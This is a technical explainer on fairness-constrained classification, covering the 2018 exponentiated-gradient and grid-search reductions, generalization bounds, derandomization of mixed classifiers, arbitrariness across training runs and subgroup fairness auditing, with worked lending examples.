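Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of classifiers, H, can fit data by luck. A coin toss assigns +1 or −1 to each of n people, and a classifier's score is the sum of the numbers of the people it approves, divided by n. The complexity, R_n(H), is the expected highest score in the family, for the set of n people that makes this expectation largest. A family that can produce any list of predictions can approve exactly the people with +1, so its complexity stays at about 1/2 however large n is. For most common families, including linear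 rules with bounded weights, the complexity shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The analysis also loosens each training limit c_k by a slack ε_k, large enough to cover the sampling error in that constraint. Without the slack, the best truly fair mixture, Q*, might fail a constraint on the training sample by chance, and the proof could not compare Q̂ with Q*.

Theorem 2 of the 2018 paper combines all three sources of error. In the usual case, with high probability,

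err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + a term that shrinks like 1/√n

γ_k(Q̂) ≤ c_k + (1 + 2ν)/B + terms that shrink like 1/√n_j.

These are now errors and rates in the population. Here n_j is the number of training examples in event j, such as membership of one group, and there is one such term for each moment in the constraint.

Theorem 3 sets ν and B so that the optimization error shrinks as fast as the sampling error, which requires ν to fall like 1/√n and B to grow like √n. The worst-case number of rounds in Theorem 1 is proportional to B²/ν², so it grows like n². Leaving out constants, ν is 0.01 and B is 100 for 10,000 examples. These are the settings that gave a worst case of 2.6 billion rounds for two groups. Ten times as much data would multiply that number by 100, and each round would also take longer.

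### How much disparity the bound allows

The appendix of the 2018 paper gives the constants. The allowance for a moment estimated from n_j people is

2R_(n_j)(H) + 2/√n_j + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n_j)),

where δ is the accepted chance that this estimate is further off than the allowance. The slack ε_k adds up the allowances of the moments in constraint k. The final bound contains 2ε_k, because the algorithm loosened the training limit by ε_k and the true disparity can exceed the training disparity by another ε_k.

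For a group of 1,000 people and δ = 0.05, the last two terms are 0.063 and 0.043, and twice their sum is 0.21. So even ignoring model complexity, the theorem allows a classifier that satisfies the training constraint to have a selection rate for this group 21 percentage points from the pooled rate. Sampling error in the pooled rate adds another 7 points if the data cover 10,000 people.

| People in the group | Disparity allowed by the group's sampling terms |
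|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 |

Reducing the allowance to 5 points takes about 18,000 people in the group. With δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees only 80% confidence, because demographic parity with two groups needs three moments and the overall error to be close to their true values, and each can fail with probability 0.05. Guaranteeing 95% confidence requires δ = 0.0125, which raises the figure of 0.21 to 0.23.

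Real disparities are usually much smaller than this, because the bound covers the worst case. It includes the term 2/√n_j because the theorem covers any function g_j. Under demographic parity, g_j is the prediction, and the same argument works without that term, which leaves 0.09 for 1,000 people. For a single classifier chosen in advance, the standard error of a selection rate among 1,000 people is at most 1.6 percentage points.

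The smallest group determines the overall guarantee, because disparity is the largest gap of any group and extra data on one group doesn't improve the estimate for another. Equalized odds divides the data further, by label. If the lender has 1,000 past applicants, including 400 in group a, of whom 96 repaid, the sampling terms allow an error of 0.34 in group a's selection rate and 0.69 in its true positive rate. Adding thousands of applicants from group b would tighten the bound on overall error but leave both figures unchanged.

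### What "most accurate" depends on

Q* is the best fair mixture of classifiers in the chosen family, so matching it may be a low standard. If the lender's family lacked h2, the most accurate fair option would be to refuse everyone, with an error of 35%, and a run that returned this option would satisfy the theorem. A richer family can contain a better Q*, but its higher Rademacher complexity weakens the guarantee of getting close to Q*.

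The derivation also assumes an exact oracle. If the learner's replies can miss the lowest Lagrangian by up to τ, the stopping test can understate the learner's possible gain by the same amount, and the first inequality becomes

L(Q̂, λ̂) ≤ err(Q) + ν + τ.

The auditor's inequality doesn't depend on the oracle, so the error bound grows from 2ν to 2ν + τ, and the violation bound becomes (1 + 2ν + τ)/B.

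The size of τ depends on the multipliers, because they scale the weights. At the lender's equilibrium, the average weight per applicant is about 1, so a learner that misses the best reply by 1% of the total weight has a τ of about 0.01. If the average multipliers instead put a budget of 100 on group a's low selection rate, the average weight is about 120, and the same 1% gives a τ of 1.2. The accuracy guarantee then holds for any classifier, since no error rate exceeds 1. With ν = 0.01, the bound on the violation rises only from about 1 point to 2.2 points.

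The bound on violations also assumes that some mixture can satisfy the constraints. Suppose the bank with 320 customers capped the error at 20% in each group, but no rule based on payment records had an error below 25% in either group. The game with a finite budget would still have a saddle point, so the algorithm could stop normally, with a small ν, and return a mixture that exceeds the caps by 5 points. The bank can detect this by checking the violation on the training data. With B = 100, ν = 0.01 and an exact oracle, the violation would stay below 1.02 points if the constraints were feasible. A violation of 5 points therefore means that the caps are impossible to meet or that the learner's replies were poor.

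Finally, the theorems assume that the training examples are drawn independently from the population the classifier will serve. If only the sizes of the groups change, each group's selection rate stays the same, so parity still holds. But if a recession cuts h1's approval rate in group b from 50% to 40%, the lender's fair mixture will approve 34% of group b and still approve 36.5% of group a. A larger sample from before the recession would not prevent this gap.

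### Labels for approved applicants only

A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, point out that employers and advertisers have the same problem. An employer, for example, sees only the work of the people it hired. If the bank enforces fairness on the data it has, the classifier can still be very unfair in the population.

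Suppose, in the bank's table, that an earlier policy had refused every Green applicant with a weak record. The records would then lack 120 Green people, 30 of whom would have repaid. On the remaining data, approving only applicants with strong records gives Green a true positive rate of 100%, against 90% for Blue, although Green's real rate is 50%. Green's false positive rate also looks higher, at 100% against 50%. The auditor would therefore raise the penalty for approving Green applicants, even though more of them are wrongly refused. Collecting more data under the same policy would repeat the mistake.

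Bechavod and colleagues' algorithm starts by approving everyone for a while. This reveals every label and satisfies their fairness constraint of equal false positive rates, because both groups' rates are 100%. It then estimates the constraint from these data and uses the 2018 reduction to find fair classifiers as it continues to learn.

Over T applicants, the number of extra mistakes compared with the best fair policy grows like T^(2α), and the allowance for extra unfairness shrinks like T^(−α), where the user chooses α between 1/4 and 1/2. Ignoring constants, a lender with 10,000 applicants could have about 100 extra mistakes with an allowance of 10 points, or about 1,000 with an allowance of 3 points. A matching lower bound shows that this trade-off is the best possible. A lender could still be reluctant to accept the initial phase, particularly if 65% of its applicants would default, as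 in the example with three classifiers.

### Networks that memorize the training data

A network that classifies every training example correctly has no equalized-odds violations on those data, which leaves the auditor nothing to correct. The starting multipliers cancel, so if the user demands exact equality, the algorithm stops after one round and returns the same network that ordinary training would produce.

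Both training bounds hold in this case, but the bound for new applicants is useless. A family that can fit any labels has a complexity of about 1/2, so the term 2R_n(H) alone allows a gap of 100 points. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) argues that perfect training accuracy makes it impossible to measure bias meaningfully on the training data, but that with classical models, fairness constraints imposed in training often carry over to new data.

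Experiments by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, fit this pattern. They trained an 18-layer image network to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, under equalized odds for men and women. To save memory, they used the reduction's grid-search version, which tries a range of fixed multipliers and keeps one classifier. With a tolerance of 1 point, the violation was 6.7% on the training data and 20.3% on the test data. They also ran exponentiated gradient with logistic regression, a much simpler model, at the same tolerance. From training to test data, the violation went from 6.8% to 6.7% on the Adult income dataset and from 3.8% to only 4.4% on Dutch census data.

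Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found a gap between training and test disparity for every method they tried on COMPAS, including ordinary training. The gap was especially large when data were scarce. Some fairness methods narrowed it slightly, while others made it up to twice as large as under ordinary training. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) describes networks trained with fairness constraints that were less fair on test data than a baseline network.

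### A separate data set for the auditor

One remedy is to measure violations on data that wasn't used to fit the model. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, split the training data in half. The learner fits the model on one half, and the auditor sets the multipliers from the other. Even if a network memorizes the learner's half, the auditor can still measure its mistakes on the other half.

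In Cotter and colleagues' theory, how well the constraints carry over to new data depends on the number of constraints and the size of the auditor's data, not on the complexity of the model family, because the algorithm fits only a few multipliers to the auditor's data. However, the two players now optimize different functions, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the 2018 theorems don't apply. Cotter and colleagues proved guarantees for two new algorithms, but their experiments used simpler versions without guarantees.

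The table shows test results for the version closest to the 2018 reduction, averaged over 100 runs. Violations are in percentage points beyond the permitted limit, so a negative number means the model stayed within the limit.

| Data set | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Error, shared data | Error, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.1 | −1.2 | 18.1% | 19.5% |
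| Matching business records | 4.2 | 4.1 | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Adult | 1.3 | 0.8 | 15.6% | 16.5% |
| COMPAS | 2.9 | 0.6 | 34.9% | 37.8% |

The benefit of separate data is clearest on COMPAS. A network trained without a constraint broke the limit by only 0.4 points on its training data but by 4.6 points on test data, so an auditor looking at the training data had little to correct. Using separate data removed most of the test violation but added 2.9 points of error, presumably in part because the learner had only half as many examples. On the business records, the split raised the error by 3.5 points and barely changed the violation.

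Held-out data help only if the model itself doesn't train on them. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning* also describes training a network normally and then adjusting all of it with a fairness penalty on a held-out set. The network overfitted again, this time to the held-out set. Cotter and colleagues avoid this by fitting only the multipliers on held-out data. But their auditor still affects the model only through penalties on the learner's data, and a network flexible enough to memorize those data may hardly respond to the penalties, as Byrd and Lipton found with example weights.

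### Margins and balanced batches

Deng and colleagues' method, FIFA, changes the learner's loss instead. A network normally gives each label a score and predicts the label with the highest score. During training, FIFA subtracts a margin from the correct label's score, so a barely correct prediction is still penalized. Groups with few examples can get larger margins, which push the decision boundary further from those groups' training examples and leave more room for new members who differ from them.

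On the celebrity photographs, with a tolerance of 1 point, the test violation was 2.8% with FIFA and 20.3% without it. At tolerances of 5 and 10 points, it was about 3% with FIFA, and 18% and 26% without it. With logistic regression on the Adult data, FIFA reduced the violation from 6.7% to 2.8%, and on the Dutch data the violation hardly changed. These figures probably overstate FIFA's benefit, because Deng and colleagues report the settings that did best on the test data, and FIFA had more settings to tune. However, they repeated the photograph experiment 20 times with the chosen settings, and the advantage persisted.

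Laakom and colleagues tried something simpler. They trained neural networks on small batches of examples, drawing half of each batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS examples and gender as the protected attribute, this cut one method's test disparity from 2.6 points to 0.3, another's from 9.8 to 0.8, and a third's only from 13.6 to 12.6. All three methods add a fairness penalty to the loss, so the results may not transfer to the reduction, which relies on its own example weights.

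### Bounds from 2026

Newer theory gives tighter guarantees for randomized classifiers. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, start from a bound on the gap between two groups with m_a and m_b training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap on new data is at most the training gap plus

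√((KL + ln(4√m_a/δ))/(2m_a)) + √((KL + ln(4√m_b/δ))/(2m_b)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which replaces Rademacher complexity, measures how far the final mixture is from one the user fixed before seeing the data. If the lender starts with equal weights on its three classifiers, the KL divergence is 0.54 for the fair mixture. With 1,000 people in each group and δ = 0.05, the gap on new applicants is at most 13 points larger than the training gap, and those 13 points already account for model complexity.

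Bastian and colleagues prove tighter bounds and extend them to a single deterministic classifier that takes a weighted vote. They also use the bounds as the training objective, so the algorithm minimizes a combination of guaranteed error and guaranteed disparity. The 2018 bounds apply to a classifier only after training.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (November 2026) gives two conditions under which demographic parity on the training data carries over to the population. The information the model contains about the training sample must grow more slowly than the sample, and no group's share of the population may shrink towards zero. A model that memorizes its data can fail the first condition even if it has learned almost nothing about group membership, because it can still overfit the other features.

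## Replacing the randomized classifier with a single one

The guarantees apply to the mixture as a whole, but a single classifier drawn at random from it decides each application. In the lender's fair mixture, h1 decides a quarter of applications and h2 decides the rest. The draw affects the outcome only when the two classifiers disagree. An applicant only h1 would approve has a one-in-four chance of a loan, and an applicant only h2 would approve has a three-in-four chance.

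In the lender example, chance decides roughly a fifth to a quarter of applications. When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree about someone, exactly one of them is wrong, so h1 and h2, with error rates of 10% and 14%, can disagree about at most 24% of applicants. Their selection rates differ by 22 points in group a and 18 points in group b, so they must disagree about at least 19.6% of all applicants.

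Parity holds only on average over these draws. Two applicants with identical files can get different answers, and one applicant can get different answers on different days. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, point out that this conflicts with the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. Randomness also makes a system harder to test and debug, and it lets people improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If a randomized spam filter catches 99% of spam, a spammer who sends the same email hundreds of times can expect some copies to get through. A loan applicant with a one-in-four chance of approval each time who applies five times has a 76% chance of at least one approval. Parity also fails if one group reapplies more often than the other.

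### Defenses of the draw

The main argument for randomizing is that a single classifier can meet some constraints only by losing a lot of accuracy. Without choosing at random, the lender could achieve exact parity only by refusing everyone.

The lender could also tell any applicant their exact chance of approval, which it can calculate from the list of classifiers and their probabilities that Fairlearn provides.

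Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta add that people often accept a lottery as fair, whatever their own result, if they trust how it works. The lender's lottery is awkward, though, because its odds are unequal. If h1 and h2 disagree about as few people as their selection rates allow, everyone with a three-in-four chance is in group a and everyone with a one-in-four chance is in group b.

Finally, the lender can draw once per person and store the result, which removes the benefit of reapplying, though two identical applicants may still get different answers. Fairlearn's seed setting makes a call reproducible, but it is not a safe substitute for storing each result. A lender that processes applications one at a time with the same seed would repeat the same draw for everyone, so one fixed rule would decide every case and the balance between h1 and h2 would be lost.

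### How many classifiers the mixture needs

The algorithm may run for dozens of rounds or more, but the final mixture needs at most one more classifier than there are constraints. Cotter and colleagues proved this in their 2018 work on non-differentiable constraints.

Suppose the algorithm has found T classifiers, and a linear program chooses their probabilities to minimize error under m fairness constraints. If the constraints can be met, some optimal solution lies at a corner of the set of allowed solutions. Because there are T unknown probabilities, at least T conditions hold with equality at a corner. One is that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most m are fairness constraints. The others, at least T − m − 1 of them, each require a classifier's probability to be no less than zero. Those classifiers therefore have probability zero, which leaves at most m + 1 classifiers with positive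 probability.

Only independent constraints add to the number of classifiers a mixture needs. The lender's four demographic parity constraints all limit the same selection gap, so two classifiers are enough. Bechavod and colleagues prove this case geometrically. They plot each classifier as a point, with its selection gap on the horizontal axis and its error on the vertical axis. The mixtures fill the polygon around these points, and a best allowed mixture lies on an edge joining two classifiers. For the lender, the edge from h1 to h2 has an error of 13% where the gap is zero.

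Equalized odds for two groups limits two independent gaps, so it needs at most three classifiers. With four groups, demographic parity needs at most four classifiers and equalized odds at most seven. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) applies the same linear-programming step to a similar algorithm that minimizes disparity instead of error, and gets at most two classifiers.

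Sometimes one classifier is enough. Cotter and colleagues studied a Google task, predicting whether a search query calls for a map, in which the reduced mixture put all its weight on a single classifier despite ten constraints. They also tried keeping only the best classifier from the whole run. With their preferred algorithm, this classifier was never worse than the reduced mixture on both test error and test violation at once, but it could be better on one and worse on the other. When matching business records, it had an error of 17.0%, compared with 19.8% for the mixture, but it exceeded the constraints by 17.1 points, compared with 9.0.

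Their algorithms differ from the 2018 reduction, and the result depends on the task. When Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta later trained models under 24 constraints, mixtures of only three to five classifiers violated the constraints much less than the best single classifiers did.

### Grid search

Agarwal and colleagues offer a second reduction, grid search, for users who want one classifier and can accept lower accuracy or a modest violation of the fairness constraints. Every classifier in the equilibrium mixture is a best reply to the equilibrium multipliers, so if the lender knew those multipliers, one call to the learner would return such a classifier. The lender doesn't know them in advance, so grid search tries many values, trains one classifier for each, and lets the user choose among the classifiers based on their error and disparity.

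With two groups, demographic parity requires searching over only one number, the adjustment to the cost of approving someone in group a. The two groups' adjustments cancel when weighted by group share, so the lender's adjustment for group b is always −2/3 of the one for group a. Under equalized odds, the adjustments cancel separately among people who repaid and among people who defaulted, so the search covers two numbers.

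No value on the lender's grid produces an exactly fair classifier. Each value is a fixed Lagrange multiplier, and for any fixed multiplier the learner returns h1 or h2, neither of which satisfies parity, so a finer grid doesn't help.

*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) notes that, in general, some solutions of the penalized problem don't solve the constrained one, even at the optimal multipliers. A larger family of classifiers often has members closer to parity. In the 2018 experiments, grid search did about as well on test data as exponentiated gradient.

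Grid search becomes impractical with more groups. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. Even a fairly coarse grid, with ten values per dimension, would require training 1,000 classifiers for demographic parity and a million for equalized odds. At one second per classifier, the equalized odds search would take almost 12 days. Agarwal and colleagues thought both searches would take too much computation and left grid search out of their four-group experiment.

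*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes a way to get a single classifier with less computation, for a related method. It runs the full game, fixes the multipliers at the resulting values, and trains one last classifier. This avoids the grid but still picks only one of the classifiers that the mixture needs. In the lender's game with a learning rate of 2, the average multiplier settles at 0.141, above the break-even value of 0.1, so the last classifier would be h2.

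### Turning a mixture into one rule

Another approach keeps the mixture's probabilities and removes the randomness afterwards. Under the lender's fair mixture, every applicant has an approval probability of 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. The standard conversion, thresholding, approves everyone whose probability exceeds 50%. For the lender, the result is exactly h2, so h2's 6-point disparity returns.

Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta prove that thresholding changes any group's rate by at most the probability that the randomized classifier gives its less likely answer, averaged over the group. If h1 and h2 disagree about 22% of group a, and the less likely answer has a 25% probability in those cases, the limit is 0.22 × 25% = 5.5 points. Thresholding raises the group's selection rate by exactly this much, from 36.5% to 42%, so the bound can be reached.

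They also prove that no single rule can imitate a mixture well if many people have identical features and the mixture's decisions about them are very uncertain. The bank with 320 customers is an extreme case, because payment records are its only feature. If it tolerates a disparity of 10 points, one of its most accurate mixtures approves all strong records and 60% of weak ones. Weak records make up 75% of Green, so 45% of Green customers get a loan despite a weak record. A single rule must approve all the weak records or none, which changes that figure to 75% or 0%, at least 30 points off.

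Hashing relies on files having enough detail to tell most people apart, which real files usually do. A hash function turns each file into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same file. The lender approves an applicant if this number is no higher than the mixture's probability of approving them. Over many different files, the approval rates are close to the mixture's. If each group has 10,000 distinct and equally common files, and the classifiers disagree as little as possible, the theorem implies that both groups' approval rates stay within about 1.3 percentage points of the mixture's with 95% probability.

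Hashing gives identical applicants the same answer, but a trivial difference between two applicants can lead to opposite decisions. A spammer could change the spacing in an email to get a new draw, and an applicant could change a reported income by a dollar. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta credit the computer scientist Nathan Srebro with observing that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one isn't necessarily an improvement.

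Their compromise, variable binning, first sorts similar people into clusters. It then divides each cluster into ranges whose sizes match the mixture's probabilities and assigns one classifier to each range. The lender would use h1 for about a quarter of each cluster and h2 for the rest. Neighbors within a range get the same classifier, but people on either side of a boundary may not. Larger clusters give more neighbors the same classifier but reproduce the mixture's rates less accurately.

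The first task, tested on six data sets, was to give a protected group and the overall population similar true positive rates at several false positive rates. Thresholding did poorly on three of the data sets. On law school data, it changed the fairness measure by 11 points on test examples, compared with 3 for hashing and 2 for variable binning. Variable binning was less reliable in a second task, which was to match the distributions of numerical predictions. On Wikipedia comments, it changed the fairness measure by 18 points, compared with 1 for hashing.

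*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies how to remove a classifier's randomness while still treating similar people similarly. Treating similar people similarly also discourages manipulation, because people gain little from small changes to their files.

### Arbitrariness between training runs

A deterministic classifier can still make arbitrary decisions about individuals. Many learning algorithms use random numbers during training, and a new seed can produce a model that is just as accurate overall but reverses the decisions for some people. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, tested how fairness methods, including the 2018 reduction, affect this arbitrariness. They trained ten models that differed only in their seed, applied each fairness method, and compared the models' scores for each person.

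On data about US high school students, the original models made mostly the same predictions. After a fairness intervention, predictions stayed consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. On Brazilian exam data, fairness methods cut the average gap in true and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But disagreement between models rose sharply for the half of people whose scores varied most under the reduction. A loose fairness constraint caused about as much disagreement as a strict one. Not every method had this problem, and one of the others produced models that agreed on 90% of people.

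A constraint can increase disagreement between classifiers even though it rules some of them out. Long and colleagues give an example with a single cut-off score. Without a constraint, one cut-off is the most accurate, but its average gap in error rates is 0.15. A limit of 0.10 rules it out and leaves two equally accurate cut-offs, one on each side of it, so decisions about people with scores between the two depend on an arbitrary choice.

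They also prove that group fairness puts no useful limit on arbitrariness in the worst case. For example, ten classifiers could each have an error of 10%, with each wrong about a different tenth of every group. Each classifier would be equally accurate across groups, yet every person would get conflicting predictions. Real models, however, tend to make many of the same mistakes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the overlap between models' predictions matters more than the number of equally good models, and that arbitrariness may be far milder than the worst case.

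The burden can also fall unevenly. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) compared models trained on photographs of faces and found that the share of people the models often disagreed about was twice as high in the Asian group as in any other racial group. Adjusting cut-offs to equalize accuracy increased disagreement. Research summarized in *Same Model, Different People* (2026) found that measures of disparity also vary between training runs, so a lender that trains only once may report an unusually good or bad result.

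Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of several models as a remedy. The chance that two such averages differ by more than a given amount falls exponentially with the number of models in each. Averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data, or 17 on the high school data, reduced the variation to that of the original models. The averaged models stayed fair in these tests, but this is not guaranteed, because applying a cut-off to an average can break a constraint that each model satisfies. Retraining a large model 30 times may also take too much computation.

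Disagreement between models may matter less when a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that earlier research generally didn't test whether differences between models change their users' decisions.

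## Auditing many overlapping subgroups

A classifier can accept men and women at equal rates, and black and white people at equal rates, while rejecting every black woman. Kearns and colleagues give an example with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. The classifier accepts all the black men and white women and rejects everyone else. Its selection rate is 50% for each sex and each race, so it satisfies demographic parity on both attributes. If the true labels are assigned by coin toss, it also satisfies equalized odds on both. Kearns and colleagues call this kind of unfairness to subgroups "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party.

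A similar problem has come up in court. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five black women sued the company over its seniority system. The evidence showed discrimination against black women but not against women as a whole. The court refused to let the plaintiffs sue specifically on behalf of black women, and the judge worried about a proliferation of protected classes.

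With two yes-or-no attributes, the lender can treat the four combinations as four groups, as Agarwal and colleagues did with race and sex on the Adult data. But each further attribute doubles the number of combinations, so the 2018 reduction soon becomes unworkable.

### Which groups count, and how much

No imperfect classifier can be fair to every conceivable group, since one such group is the people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness only for groups defined by a simple rule on the protected attributes. The rule may be a conjunction, such as "black and female and disabled", or a linear threshold, which includes everyone whose weighted total of attributes exceeds a cut-off. Twenty attributes give about a million conjunctions and infinitely many linear thresholds.

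Subgroup fairness then requires

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ, for every group g in the class.

Under demographic parity, α(g) is the share of the population in g, and β(g) is the distance between g's selection rate and the overall rate. For false positives, α(g) is the share of the population who are in g and have label 0, and β(g) is the distance between g's false positive rate and the overall one. The user chooses the limit γ. In the gerrymandering example, black women are 25% of the population and their selection rate is 50 points too low, so the product α(g)β(g) is 0.125.

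Multiplying this product by the size of the population gives a number of decisions. Among 10,000 people, if γ is 0.005, any group can receive up to 50 more or 50 fewer acceptances than it would at the overall rate.

Rates measured on small groups are unreliable, and Hsu and colleagues describe weighting by group size as a concession to this problem. The gaps allowed by a γ of 0.005 show that the concession is large.

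| Group's share of the population | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 10% | 5 points |
| 2% | 25 points |
| 1% | 50 points |

If the overall selection rate is 50%, no gap can exceed 50 points, so a group with 1% of the population or less has no protection. Groups defined by many attributes are often that small. For example, eight independent attributes that each split the population in half produce groups with 0.4% of the population each.

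Sampling error alone doesn't justify so much leniency. When a group shrinks to a quarter of its size, the sampling error in its rate doubles, but the allowed gap quadruples. A smaller γ would protect smaller groups, but it would usually reduce accuracy and would take more data to verify.

### Why the 2018 reduction can't keep up

The 2018 bound on the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so going from two groups to a million multiplies the worst case by only about nine. The sample needed to estimate all the weighted gaps grows with the number of attributes, not the number of groups, so neither the number of rounds nor the amount of data is the obstacle.

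The difficulty is the amount of computation in each round. Exponentiated gradient keeps one multiplier per constraint, updates all of them, and sums over them to compute the learner's costs. Forty attributes give about a trillion conjunctions and therefore about two trillion multipliers. Linear thresholds on 18 attributes can divide 1,994 examples in up to about 10^44 ways. With this many groups, an auditor has to find the worst-treated one without listing them all.

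### Finding the worst group by predicting decisions

Suppose someone tries to guess a classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone, guessing "accepted" for everyone in group g and "rejected" for everyone else. If the decisions had nothing to do with membership of g, some guesses would still be right by chance. Hsu and colleagues prove an identity that amounts to

share of correct guesses − share expected by chance = 2 × α(g) × (g's selection rate − overall rate).

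The factor of 2 arises because the total number of acceptances is fixed, so each acceptance in g beyond the overall rate means one fewer outside it. This makes one more guess of "accepted" right inside g and one more guess of "rejected" right outside it.

If g is black men in the gerrymandering example, the guesses are right for black men, black women and white men. That is 75% of people, compared with 50% by chance. Half of the excess is 0.125, the weighted gap for black men. If a classifier accepts too few people from g, the guesses do worse than chance and the opposite guesses do better. A group and its complement always have the same weighted gap, so the auditor can report either one.

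Finding an unfairly treated group is therefore a prediction problem in which the classifier's decisions serve as the labels. In agnostic learning, the task is to find a good rule in a class that may contain no perfect one. Weak agnostic learning requires only a rule noticeably better than guessing, whenever the class contains one. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing and weak agnostic learning are equivalent.

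The proof is short when the classifier accepts half of all people, because the chance rate is then 50% for every group:

- **From learning to auditing.** Give the learning algorithm the protected attributes, with the classifier's decisions as labels. If some group has a weighted gap of γ, its rule or the opposite rule is right with probability 1/2 + 2γ, so the algorithm must return a rule that beats a coin toss. By the identity, that rule picks out an unfairly treated group.
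- **From auditing to learning.** Take any learning problem in which half the labels are positive, and treat the labels as if a classifier had made them. If some rule beats a coin toss, its group has a weighted gap. The auditor then finds a group with a gap nearly as large, and that group's rule or its opposite also beats a coin toss.

The same argument covers false positives if the auditor looks only at people with label 0.

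When the overall selection rate isn't one half, the auditor can use cost-sensitive classification, just as the learner does. The cost of including a person in the group is that person's probability of acceptance minus the overall rate, and the cost of leaving the person out is zero. The group with the lowest total cost has the largest shortfall in acceptances, weighted by group size. A second call with the signs reversed finds the largest weighted excess. This works because weighting by group size makes each violation a sum over the group's members, whereas an unweighted gap would be that sum divided by the group's size.

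### Even checking a classifier is hard

The equivalence also means that auditing is intractable in the worst case, just as finding the best linear classifier is. Kearns and colleagues showed that, under standard complexity assumptions, there are data distributions on which no polynomial-time algorithm can audit for subgroups defined by conjunctions or linear thresholds. This holds even for checking one fixed classifier.

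Real data may be easier to audit than the worst case, so Hsu and colleagues studied attributes that follow independent bell curves. They proved that even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any useful audit for linear thresholds if the learning with errors problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. Their proof constructs a classifier whose decisions depend on a secret direction in the space of attributes. A linear threshold along that direction picks out an unfairly treated group, but the decisions look random to anyone who doesn't know the direction. An efficient auditor that could detect whether such a group exists, even without identifying it, would solve learning with errors.

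Hsu and colleagues also gave an algorithm for the case where every group's boundary passes through the population average, so that each group contains exactly half the population. It can audit to any fixed tolerance in polynomial time. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) showed that this result can't be improved much. Under the same cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can handle a tolerance that shrinks even slightly faster than 1/√(log d) as the number of attributes d grows.

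In practice, auditors use ordinary learning algorithms, which are not guaranteed to find an unfairly treated group when one exists. If an auditor reports such a group, anyone can check the group's rates and confirm that the classifier is unfair. If the auditor finds none, the classifier may be fair or the search may have failed.

### Two ways to play the game

Kearns and colleagues swap the players' roles from the 2018 reduction. The auditor gives a best response each round by finding the worst-treated group and putting its whole budget B on that group, so it doesn't have to store a multiplier for every group. The learner adapts gradually, because if it gave its best response to the latest penalty, play could cycle forever, as it did when the lender's auditor always penalized the last classifier.

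A natural way to be gradual is to choose the classifier that would have done best against all the penalties so far. Learning theorists call this "follow the leader", and an opponent can exploit it because it is predictable. Follow the Perturbed Leader, which Kalai and Vempala analyzed in 2005, adds random noise. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner adds up the costs produced by all the groups the auditor has penalized so far.
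2. It adds a fresh random number to the cost of predicting 1 for each person and calls its oracle. Repeating this with new noise gives a sample of classifiers.
3. The auditor calls its own oracle to find the group that this sample treats worst, and penalizes that group.

The final classifier is a mixture drawn from all the rounds. If both oracles are exact, then with high probability its error is within ν of the lowest error that subgroup fairness allows, and no group's weighted gap exceeds γ by more than a constant times ν. The running time is polynomial.

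The number of rounds no longer depends on the number of groups, but it grows with the square root of the number of examples, n. Kearns and colleagues set it to 4√n ln(2/δ)/ν⁴, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 1,994 examples, δ = 0.05 and ν = 0.05, this comes to about 105 million rounds, each with many calls to the learner's oracle. They didn't use this algorithm in their experiments.

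They used fictitious play, a method that George Brown proposed in 1949. Each player gives its best response to the average of everything the other has played. The learner minimizes error plus the average of all past penalties, and the auditor finds the group that the equal mixture of all past classifiers treats worst. The method involves no noise and needs only one best response from each player per round, but Julia Robinson's 1951 proof guarantees convergence only in the limit, with no useful bound on the number of rounds.

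It can be slow, as the lender's game shows. Suppose B = 1, γ = 0 and the mixture starts with h1 alone. When the mixture reaches eight classifiers, two h1 and six h2, its selection gap is zero. But the average penalty still reflects the early rounds, so the learner keeps choosing h2 until the gap is 3.3 points in group a's favor. It then overcorrects, and with 21 classifiers the gap is 11 points in group b's favor. The next peak, at 71 classifiers, is about 5 points. Exponentiated gradient had reduced the gap to 2 points by round 10.

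### Predicting crime in 1,994 communities

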